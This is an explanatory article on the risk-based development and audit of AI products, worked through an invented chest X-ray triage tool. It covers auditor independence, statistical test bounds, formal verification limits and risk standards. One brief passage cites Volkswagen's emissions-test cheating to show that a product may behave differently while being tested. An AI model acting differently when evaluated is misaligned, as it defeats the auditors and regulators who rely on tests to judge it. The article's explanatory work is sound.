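# Risk-based development and audit of AI products: performance, compliance and trustworthiness

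## What is checked in an AI product audit, and by whom

An audit is a systematic, documented comparison of evidence with stated criteria, made by someone sufficiently independent of what they examine. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing, the best-known kind, from 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. It treats safety audits of factories, airlines and food producers as an equally well-established tradition. Regulators, companies and researchers now audit AI products too. An AI product is a system containing a trained model, together with its software, instructions and intended use, as a user receives it. Its provider is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

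Auditors of an AI product check whether it performs as the provider claims, whether it meets the applicable laws and standards, and whether the people it affects can rely on it. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and no test can show that a product carries none. The provider therefore sets an acceptable level of risk and gathers evidence on whether the product meets it, and the auditors spend most of their effort where an error would do the most damage. According to Mökander, financial auditors made a similar change in the 1980s, when they moved from verifying past transactions towards examining the processes that might go wrong.

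### An invented example: sorting chest X-rays

An example product for hospital radiology departments takes in frontal chest X-rays of adults from the hospital's fixed and portable machines. For each image, its model computes a score for signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the software marks the image and moves it to the front of the radiologists' queue. The product does nothing else, and a radiologist still reads every image and makes the diagnosis. The provider is a software company, the deployer is a hospital and the users are its radiologists. The product's errors affect patients, who never see it.

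When the product misses a collapsed lung, the image keeps its ordinary place in the queue, or may slip back as other images move ahead of it. A hurried radiologist may also take the absence of a mark as a sign that the image can wait. Some collapsed lungs are small and heal without treatment, but one in which pressure builds up in the chest can kill quickly. A single false alarm does less damage, because a radiologist looks at an unaffected patient early and someone else waits a little longer. But radiologists who see too many false alarms stop hurrying to check the images the product marks.

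Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images show a collapsed lung, and that the product marks 18 of these and 49 of the other 980. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 90 per cent, but 49 of its 67 marks, nearly three in four, are false alarms.

### Audit, test, inspection and certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, a laboratory tests a product when it runs 1,000 X-rays through it and reports a sensitivity of 90 per cent. To decide whether 90 per cent is enough, an auditor obtains the relevant information, including the test report, and determines how far the product fulfils requirements set beforehand. In the terms of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the auditor compares audit evidence, which must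 be verifiable, with the audit criteria. Each comparison produces a finding, and the auditor reaches a conclusion by considering all the findings in light of the audit's purpose.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide* (2026) contains an example that illustrates, perhaps unintentionally, the difference between testing and auditing. A public body plans a system for screening job applications and requires it to pre-select at least 90 per cent of them correctly. The model reaches 85 per cent accuracy on a separate test dataset, but the system still goes into use, with an alarm set for accuracy below 80 per cent. A tester would only have to report the 85 per cent, whereas an auditor would have to record a shortfall or establish that the two figures measure different things, and would want to know who accepted the lower one.

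In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, inspection is the examination of an object to determine whether it conforms to requirements, if necessary by professional judgement. In ordinary speech it more often means a visit from an authority, as when the US Food and Drug Administration inspects a manufacturer. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts such visits among external evaluations, and ISO likewise groups statutory and regulatory audits with those of independent bodies, so authorities and commercial auditors may use similar methods, but their powers differ considerably. A statute entitles an authority's officials to inspect, whereas a commercial auditor can examine only what a contract, or a law that prescribes the audit, allows. Mökander reports the objection that technology companies can refuse auditors access to their data and models where no law for the sector exists.

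A certificate is a statement that may follow an audit. ISO/IEC call it certification when a third party states that a product fulfils the requirements, and a declaration when the provider does. An audit with a bad outcome yields no such statement, and even a favourable one "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". At TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, auditors first go through the catalogue of requirements, study documents and hold interviews, and then inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. The company issues a certificate only after these steps, and follows it up with a monitoring audit every year and a recertification after three years.

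*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes TÜV AUSTRIA's certification scheme and the limits of its certificate. The certificate confirms that a product meets the requirements of the company's own catalogue. The scheme is not accredited, meaning that no outside body has formally attested the company's competence to run it, and the certificate does not replace the assessment required by the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. A hospital that sees a product advertised as certified still has to find out who certified it and against which criteria.

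### Who carries out the audit

ISO/IEC distinguish auditors by their relation to the product. A first-party auditor is the provider itself or a consultant it hires to work on its behalf and under its control. A second-party auditor has a user's interest in the product. It may be a hospital that examines the X-ray software before buying it, or an agency that purchases for many hospitals. A third-party auditor is independent of the product's provider and has no user's interest in it.

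Internal auditors can talk to the developers daily, see the training data and raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results. A customer auditing a product knows its own patients or machines better than anyone else but depends on what the provider will show. An independent body is more credible, but the provider often pays its fees, so rules are needed to protect its independence.

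Writers define "audit" differently. ISO includes internal audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a stricter kind, which only independent outsiders with formal access to the system may conduct. It must end in a definite outcome such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment typically produces an open-ended list of risks. This definition excludes work by journalists and researchers who test a system without its owner's help, as the news organisation ProPublica did when it found racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for the US justice system. Mökander counts such work as auditing and traces it to field experiments in the social sciences. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The narrower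 definition fits the X-ray software better, because an outsider without access could hardly feed it images.

Even with access, an auditor must decide how much to do first-hand. The auditor can run the model on a fresh sample of X-rays or review the tests that the provider has already made. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, the first option protects better against rubber-stamping, while the second is more efficient, at least where the provider has a good internal audit team. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between information that developers disclose, whose correctness the auditor has to trust, and access that allows the auditor to experiment. An auditor can use such experiments as spot checks to judge how far to trust the disclosed information.

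An audit may also examine the organisation instead of the product. Mökander contrasts technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, with process-oriented audits, which examine how a provider trains its staff, assembles data, tests and monitors. ISO wrote its guidelines for process-oriented audits, and Schweighofer and colleagues found that the accredited AI schemes of 2025 concentrated on management practices or on single aspects of performance. Neither kind of audit can replace the other, because a company with exemplary procedures may still sell a model that misses collapsed lungs on images from portable machines, and a good test result for today's version is weak evidence about the next one. A product audit also needs some evidence about process, because only the provider's records can show, for instance, that the developers kept the test images out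 of the training data.

### The three checks

| Check | Question | Criteria | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the product do what the provider claims, in ordinary and difficult conditions? | The claims themselves; measurable minimum thresholds from the risk analysis | Results on independent samples; tests with rare, degraded or changed inputs |
| Compliance | Does the product meet every legal and standard requirement that applies? | Articles of law; clauses of standards | A record linking each requirement to the document, test or procedure that fulfils it |
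| Trustworthiness | Is the product safe, secure, usable and ethically defensible, also where no law demands it? | Safety and security goals; users' needs; ethical principles | Risk files; simulated attacks; trials with users; error rates by patient group; interviews |

The table separates questions and evidence, not subject matter, so a topic such as accuracy belongs in every row. If a provider advertises a sensitivity of 90 per cent, that is a performance claim, which a sound test on a suitable sample can support or refute. The same test report may also serve as evidence of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. At that sensitivity, the product misses two in every twenty patients who have the condition, which is a safety concern regardless of the advertised figure or the legal requirements.

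A product can pass one check and fail another. If the claim of 90 per cent is true but the instructions for use omit it, the product passes the performance check and may fail on compliance. Even if the figure is true and properly documented, radiologists may have begun to treat unmarked images as safe to leave until the evening. Someone has to watch the radiologists at work to find that habit, because it would not appear in the test report or the legal file.

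### Other ways to divide the work

Mökander sorts audits by whether they measure against technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethics principles. His legal audits correspond closely to the compliance check. His technical audits cover safety and robustness as well as accuracy, so they include part of the trustworthiness check. His ethics-based audits deal with what an organisation ought to do beyond the law. He regards the borders between the types as blurry, since legal auditors depend on technical methods for their evidence, and prefers to think of a continuum.

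TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is divided by subject, and in effect by profession, into three pillars: Secure Software Development, Functional Requirements, and Ethics & Data Privacy. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a first edition with 33 sections and about 200 requirements. The functional chapter was the core of that edition, although 23 of the sections dealt with ethics and data protection. Law has no separate pillar. Schweighofer and colleagues cover a product's classification under the AI Act in the functional pillar's section on risk, and they list neglecting this classification among the typical mistakes they have seen in audits. This arrangement suits a team in which a security engineer and a data scientist each take a part, but it is less convenient for a hospital lawyer who wants to know whether the provider has covered every legal duty.

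The Swiss Federal Audit Office examines how the government uses public money, so its *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide* covers more than the three checks. Under trustworthiness it lists seven areas, including reliability (largely a matter of performance), fairness, security and data protection. These apply mainly to a single application. Its other two headings, cost-effectiveness and competencies, apply to the organisation, and cover whether it gains a demonstrable benefit from AI and whether its staff know enough to use it. The three checks do not cover cost-effectiveness. A product meant to get urgent images read sooner could pass all three and still bring a hospital no benefit, if its radiologists already read those images within minutes.

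Another catalogue, for auditors of public services, roughly follows the stages of product development. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) summarises its areas as data understanding, model development, performance, and ethical considerations such as explainability and fairness. This order helps auditors who work alongside the developers. Sorting by question instead makes it harder for a provider with plenty of evidence of one kind to pass it off as evidence of another.

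### Why a learned model is harder to audit than written code

An auditor can check ordinary software against its specification. If a payroll program must deduct tax at a certain rate, the specification states the rate, a programmer wrote a rule that applies it, and the auditor can trace the requirement from the specification to the code and then to a test. A model that scores X-rays for collapsed lungs has no such hand-written rule. Its developers assembled thousands of X-rays with radiologists' labels, and a training procedure adjusted the model's numerical weights until its scores agreed with most of the labels. What the model responds to therefore depends on those images. If many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, the model may have learned to respond to the tube. It would then do well on similar images but miss untreated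 patients, whose place in the queue matters most, and an auditor would not find the fault by reading the code.

No one can write the missing specification in full either. It would have to state for every possible image whether it shows a collapsed lung, and anyone who had such a specification would not need the model. Schweighofer and colleagues face a related limit when they define the range of inputs that a product must handle. They write the definition in prose, and concede that it cannot be fully translated into mathematics and that different readers will understand it slightly differently. The auditor therefore has to rely on samples and expert labels, though experts sometimes disagree.

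*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* summarises the early TÜV AUSTRIA work as treating machine-learning systems as white boxes whose operations can be analysed in detail. This is literally true, since an auditor with access can read every weight. Verma and colleagues nonetheless count the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an auditor can learn from the weights what the model computes, but not whether that computation is a sound way to recognise a collapsed lung.

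Choosing a measure of quality is also difficult. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 ways to express the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which conflict. With 20 collapsed lungs among 1,000 images, a program that never marks anything is 98 per cent accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. Developers usually choose the measure themselves, so an auditor who only checks whether the product meets their definition of quality will miss whatever that definition leaves out. Benbouzid and colleagues favour requiring developers to set out a structured argument for why the product is good enough, which the auditor can then challenge. They would also let auditors devise their own tests, though this would make audits somewhat harder to compare.

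The *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide* warns that the output of an AI application can gradually deteriorate as reality departs from the training data. This may happen even if the model stays the same, for example when a hospital buys new X-ray machines.

Much of this requires records, and Benbouzid and colleagues found them inadequate in both of their pilot audits. One audit covered a nearly finished system that recommends settings for a safety-relevant component. The auditors could not obtain the actual data and all the models from its development because some were no longer accessible, and they recommended that the developers document thresholds for acceptable performance. The other covered the vision system of a robot for elderly people, which stops a rehabilitation exercise when the patient's face shows pain. That project was at such an early stage that there were not yet enough records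 of its data and models to audit.

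## Why the absence of risk cannot be proven

The provider of the X-ray software would like to tell hospitals that its product never misses a collapsed lung. A single missed case would refute that claim, but no number of detected cases can prove it, because the model may fail on the next image. Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that finding a bug shows that a program fails on at least one input, whereas a proof of correctness makes a claim about all inputs.

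Correct results on tested inputs do not show that a learned model will handle the inputs between them. Engineers can often make this inference for physical structures, since a bridge that carries forty tonnes will also carry twenty. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, warn that a model may handle three or four inputs properly and still fail on another that lies among them. They attribute this to the training procedure, in which a slight change in the starting values can produce a very different model. The X-ray model might mark a collapsed lung on a dark and a light version of the same image but miss it at an exposure in between.

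### How much a clean test supports

Testers can still draw a weaker conclusion, about how often the product fails. Suppose that it fails on each case with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other cases. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes, so a tester who has seen one can ask how large p could be before the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

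(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and after about 3 million, that it is below one in a million. Lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many trials, and the bound never reaches zero. Even if the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, up to one in twenty series of 300 trials would have no failures, and the provider may have got one of those by luck.

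Only images that show a collapsed lung count as trials for missed cases. At 20 such images in every 1,000, the provider has to collect about 15,000 X-rays to obtain 300 of them. If the software marks all 300, the result supports a sensitivity above 99 per cent. If it misses one, the provider needs about 475 cases to support the same claim. To support a miss rate below one in a million, the provider would need 3 million X-rays of collapsed lungs, or 150 million X-rays in all at this frequency.

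### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers have traditionally required life-critical software to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to confirm such a figure. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, so a test of a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure probability.

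In practice, developers find a bug, repair it and test again. Statisticians have built "reliability growth" models that use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the final version will be. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

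Writing several programs separately and letting them vote does not prove the absence of risk either. The gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm this at very low failure rates. For example, two X-ray models trained on images from the same hospitals would probably miss disease in some of the same patients.

These figures assume ten inputs per second, as in flight control, and slower systems need much less test time. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. The X-ray software is a slow system in this sense, since a computer can score images far faster than a hospital takes them. But somebody has to determine whether each answer was correct, a difficulty Butler and Finelli also mention, and for chest X-rays that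 takes radiologists' time.

Requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour were also the immediate trigger for *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), according to their later paper *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper argues that anyone who states a requirement as a number needs a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it, and that suppliers do not usually provide one for the most critical software. The lack of a demonstration does not make the software dangerous. In a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, Littlewood allows that a system might reach the required reliability, but nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

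Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would have to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate is no worse. They estimate that hundreds of millions of miles are needed, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. Companies can collect the miles afterwards, but by then the public is exposed to the risk, and after every software update someone has to decide how far the earlier miles still count.

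### Risks outside the calculation

The bound of 3/n applies only to failures that the testers thought to count. Testers of the X-ray software count missed cases and false alarms. Their results would not show whether the software had led hospital managers to employ fewer radiologists at night, because nobody would have listed that as a failure of the product.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists several reasons why they may not. The data can shift, users can change their behaviour in response to the product, and people can find uses for it that the developers never intended. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The paper also mentions that Volkswagen built cars to do well in emissions tests,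 which shows that a product may behave differently during testing. If the failure rate changes over time for any of these reasons, a tester would have to estimate it again for each period, which takes more trials.

Some harms have no agreed measure, so testers cannot say what would count as a trial without harm. ProPublica based its finding of racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, on how often the tool wrongly rated black and white defendants as high-risk. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both sides used the same data, and more data would not have settled which measure was right. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the problem is worse for safety, because many researchers assume they will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

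In security, random trials have limited use because an attacker searches for the one input that fails. Experts therefore try to break a design, and its reputation depends on how many attempts it has survived. A recent example is HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which confirm who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and submitted it to a selection process run by the US standards institute NIST, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

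Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack. The model worked with one researcher, who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography, and needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the grid of points underlying HAWK. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but left open whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

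The designers withdrew HAWK, which no one had yet put into use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Ducas, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and adds that a human reached similar results later in the same week. So the reviewers had not been careless. But an auditor who had accepted two years of expert review as evidence of strength would have been relying on what past attackers had failed to find with the tools they had. That evidence became much weaker when searching for flaws took less effort, although nobody had changed HAWK.

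### Formal proof as a counterexample

A mathematical proof seems to avoid Dijkstra's limit, because it can cover every input without trying any of them. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program as a theorem and proves it, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. This used to take a lot of work; the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years.

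Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds them random bytes to see whether they crash. The researchers' software compiles the library and its harness into a single program and turns "this program never crashes" into a theorem. Claude then writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and an independent checker verifies it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version.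 It found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

The proofs rule out crashes in 239 such harnesses for every input under 64 megabytes, which no amount of testing could have done. However, the theorem describes a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, and it covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues construct a small library to show how much this can leave out. Its harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But the library checks each request against the total length of the stream instead of the part still unread. A customer's program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will therefore read 16 bytes past the end. The theorem is still true despite this serious bug, because the harness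 reads only once.

Researchers are already extending these limits. Lim and colleagues have built harnesses for 29 libraries that allow every legal sequence of calls, though these harnesses are harder to prove. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a complete proof for a program on x86, a far more widely used type of processor. Even so, every proof relies on a statement of what the program should do, a model of the machine and a proof checker, and any of these may be wrong. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs of a program after its proof found no memory faults in the proved code, but did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for the Linux kernel that was run on about 64 million altered inputs and never crashed.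 Its developers did not expect these runs to add anything to the proof, but wanted to test its assumptions, such as how a real compiler and real memory behave.

Keles would like people to name the properties that someone has verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software". For the X-ray product, a proof could perhaps establish that the software never loses an image from the queue and always marks an image whose score exceeds the threshold. Both guarantees would be useful, since a lost image could lead to a death. Neither would show that the score is high when a lung has collapsed, because proving that would require a full specification, which no one can write. Nessler and colleagues accept that verification methods exist for special cases in which someone can specify a model's behaviour explicitly, but hold that full functional proofs are not available for deep learning.

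### Acceptable risk

Safety engineers have responded by defining safety so that it does not require zero risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write safety standards, defined it as freedom from unacceptable risk. The 2014 edition refers to risk "which is not tolerable" and defines tolerable risk according to the context and the current values of society. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes the same change in IEC 61508, a general standard for systems with programmable electronics that dates from the late 1990s. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, which came to seem an endless task. Under the standard, they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

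Industries have adopted different rules for deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable. British safety law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. French railway engineers ask whether a new system is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A German rule limits the additional risk of death to a small fraction of the natural death rate in the healthiest age group. Under EU law, manufacturers of medical devices must weigh the remaining risks against the benefit to patients.

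These rules can lead to different decisions about the same product. The X-ray software moves 18 of the 20 patients with a collapsed lung forward in the queue, but the other two may slip back. The new system is probably better overall than the old one, so the French rule would let it pass. The British rule would also require the provider to look for easy improvements, such as a limit on how long other images can keep overtaking an unmarked one. A programmer could add that limit in a few days, so the provider could hardly call the effort disproportionate.

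Setting an acceptable level of risk also gives testers something they can check. Nessler and colleagues want developers to derive minimum performance requirements from the risk they are prepared to accept, then test the model against them on fresh random samples. They criticise the drafters of European AI rules and standards for treating real functional guarantees as unrealistic, and argue that statistical guarantees are both possible and indispensable, much as they are for medicines. Even with the limits on testing, a few hundred well-chosen cases can support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in a hundred, which may be good enough for many products.

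### Objections to the risk-based approach

Many engineers distrust estimates of the probability that software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". It also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while admitting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A new AI product often has no failure history, so the probability in its risk file may be little more than a guess.

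In conventional risk management, an engineer has to estimate how likely a component is to fail. Nessler and colleagues point out that the developers of a model can instead set the failure rate they need as a target and work on the model until a test confirms that it meets the target. This works for fairly frequent failures on ordinary inputs, but not for one-in-a-million events, unforeseen hazards or attackers. For those, a provider would do better to record a range and the reasons for it than a single precise-looking number. Some estimate is still necessary to decide which hazards deserve the most attention.

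A moral objection is that rights should not be traded against benefits. If the X-ray software helped most patients but regularly missed collapsed lungs in one ethnic group, the average improvement would not justify those errors to a patient from that group. The objection is sound against rules that only add up gains and losses, such as a comparison of the new system's overall results with the old one's. A provider can meet much of it by treating the threshold as a minimum for every group, which no benefit elsewhere can offset, and legislators can ban some uses outright. But even a minimum permits some errors, so anyone who considers every violation of a right unacceptable will have to oppose the product itself.

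Finally, whoever sets the threshold makes a political choice, because nobody can calculate from the data how many missed patients are worth a faster queue. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft European standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, which leaves the choice largely to them. A good argument for publishing the threshold is that a provider who releases a product without stating one has still accepted some level of risk, and others can dispute that level only if they know what it is. This does not justify letting the provider choose the threshold alone, because the provider earns money from the release while patients bear the errors. An auditor can at least find out who took part in the choice, and whether they included radiologists or patients.

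## Developing the product from a risk analysis

Once a provider has decided how much harm it will accept, its developers use a risk analysis to determine how good the model has to be. They work out what could go wrong with the product, whom it would hurt and how often. Doing this before training gives them performance targets, whereas just before release they can do little more than describe the model they already have.

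### Two standards for managing risk

Manufacturers of medical devices follow the international standard ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019). The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a counterpart for AI products in general, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* links it to Article 9 of the AI Act, which obliges providers to manage the risks of high-risk AI systems. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), builds on established product safety methods, so anyone who has worked with ISO 14971 will find most of its steps familiar.

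Like the draft, ISO 14971 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Two companies with competing X-ray products could therefore both follow the standard correctly and aim for quite different sensitivities. Since there is no set figure to look up, an auditor can ask what evidence the provider had for its target and whether it chose that target before or after seeing the test results.

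The documents differ most on rights. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The draft's definition, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if nobody suffers a detriment. If the X-ray provider copied patients' images to its own servers without permission, the analysts would have to record a harm under the draft even if no patient had become sicker. The draft does not cover risks to the provider itself, such as a fine or a lost customer.

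As of early December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft. Its working group finished the text in December 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026 and was due to run until the end of July. Germany's standards institute, DIN, gave the German public until 11 November to comment, according to its page for *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC may skip the formal vote if the enquiry ends in approval, and leave the comments for the next version.

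A draft standard can fail its enquiry vote, as a companion draft on quality management did in January 2026, when it drew 1,288 comments. That draft later became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the European Commission's decision on it appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management draft has not reached that stage, so a provider who follows it gains no legal presumption of conformity.

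### From the intended purpose to a harm

The analysis starts with the intended purpose, the use for which the provider supplies the product. The draft adopts the AI Act's definition, which covers uses described in sales material as well as in the instructions. If the instructions for the X-ray software limit it to sorting the queue, but the provider claims in a brochure that it can rule out a collapsed lung, the analysts have to consider that a hospital might rely on it for that. They also list reasonably foreseeable misuse, which may be deliberate or accidental. For example, a hospital might run the software on X-rays of children, or a tired radiologist might leave all the unmarked images for the morning shift.

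Next, the analysts list the hazards and write down how each could lead to harm. One hazard is a missing mark. For example, a portable machine produces a faint image of a patient with a collapsed lung, the model's score stays below the threshold, and fifteen later images move ahead of it. Both documents call this a hazardous situation, meaning that the patient is exposed to a hazard. The patient may die if pressure builds up in the chest before anyone opens the image.

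Writing out the whole chain takes time, but each link gives the provider another place to intervene. Better images, a better model or a limit on overtaking could each have broken this chain. A nurse who noticed that the patient was struggling to breathe could also have broken it, but the provider has little influence over that.

### Two ways of finding hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a product. For each part, the analysts ask how it can fail, what would happen as a result and whether anyone would notice. In the X-ray software, the component that receives images could drop a file, or the computer that scores them could run out of memory. Many teams rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. This can give very different failures the same priority. A rare, deadly failure rated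 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, and so does a frequent nuisance rated 3, 5 and 4.

FMEA works well for files, computers and cables, but it tends to miss harm that occurs while every part works as designed. For example, radiologists may stop hurrying when the software marks an image because most marks are false alarms. FMEA is also of little help with the model. An analyst can enter "wrong score" as a failure mode, but that does not show which patients will get a wrong score.

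System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines how a system is controlled. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the hospital, managers decide how many radiologists work at night, radiologists choose which image to open, and the software changes the order of the queue. For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, perform it, perform it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

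When analysts ask these questions about the action "move the image to the front", they find other problems besides missed cases and false alarms. The software may move an image too late because it scores images in batches every ten minutes. It may also end the priority too soon. For example, if a radiologist opens a marked image and is interrupted by a phone call, the software may return the image to its ordinary place because someone has viewed it. The analysts then look for causes, including mistaken beliefs, such as a radiologist thinking that the software has cleared every unmarked image.

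STPA also has gaps. It gives no probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to rank their findings. If they leave the night manager off the diagram, they will probably overlook unsafe staffing decisions. STPA also doesn't require them to check each part, so they may miss an ordinary fault such as a corrupted file. A provider can cover many of these gaps by using both methods, but neither would show that the model recognises chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Developers can discover that only by examining the model's data and errors.

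### Estimating, reducing and recording the risk

For each chain, the analysts estimate severity and probability. The draft does not require a number for severity, so they can use a scale in words, from discomfort to death. For probability, an annex to ISO 14971 suggests two factors: the probability that the hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. In the X-ray example, developers can measure how often the software misses a collapsed lung, but they need doctors to estimate how often a miss injures someone.

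The provider compares each risk with its criteria and reduces any risk that is too high. ISO 14971 sets an order of preference for the measures. Safer design comes first because it works whatever the users do. For example, the X-ray provider could put marked images in a separate list for an on-call radiologist, so that unmarked images keep their place in the queue. Protective measures come next, such as the limit on overtaking or an alarm when the scoring stops. Warnings and training come last because they help only if people read them, remember them and have time to act on them. A warning in the manual that unmarked images may still show a collapsed lung is necessary and easy to add, but it cannot replace a limit on overtaking.

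ISO 14971 then requires someone to verify that the measure is in the product and, separately, that it works. A tester may confirm that the released version contains the limit on overtaking, then replay a busy night's images to see how long unmarked images wait. Measures can also create risks. In a long queue, the limit may put old unmarked images ahead of newly marked ones and delay the patients the product is meant to help. The analysts have to estimate that risk too.

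The provider judges the remaining risk, called the residual risk, against the same criteria. If it is still too high and no further measure is practicable, ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh it against the medical benefit. Both documents also require a judgement of the overall residual risk, because many small risks may add up to a large one.

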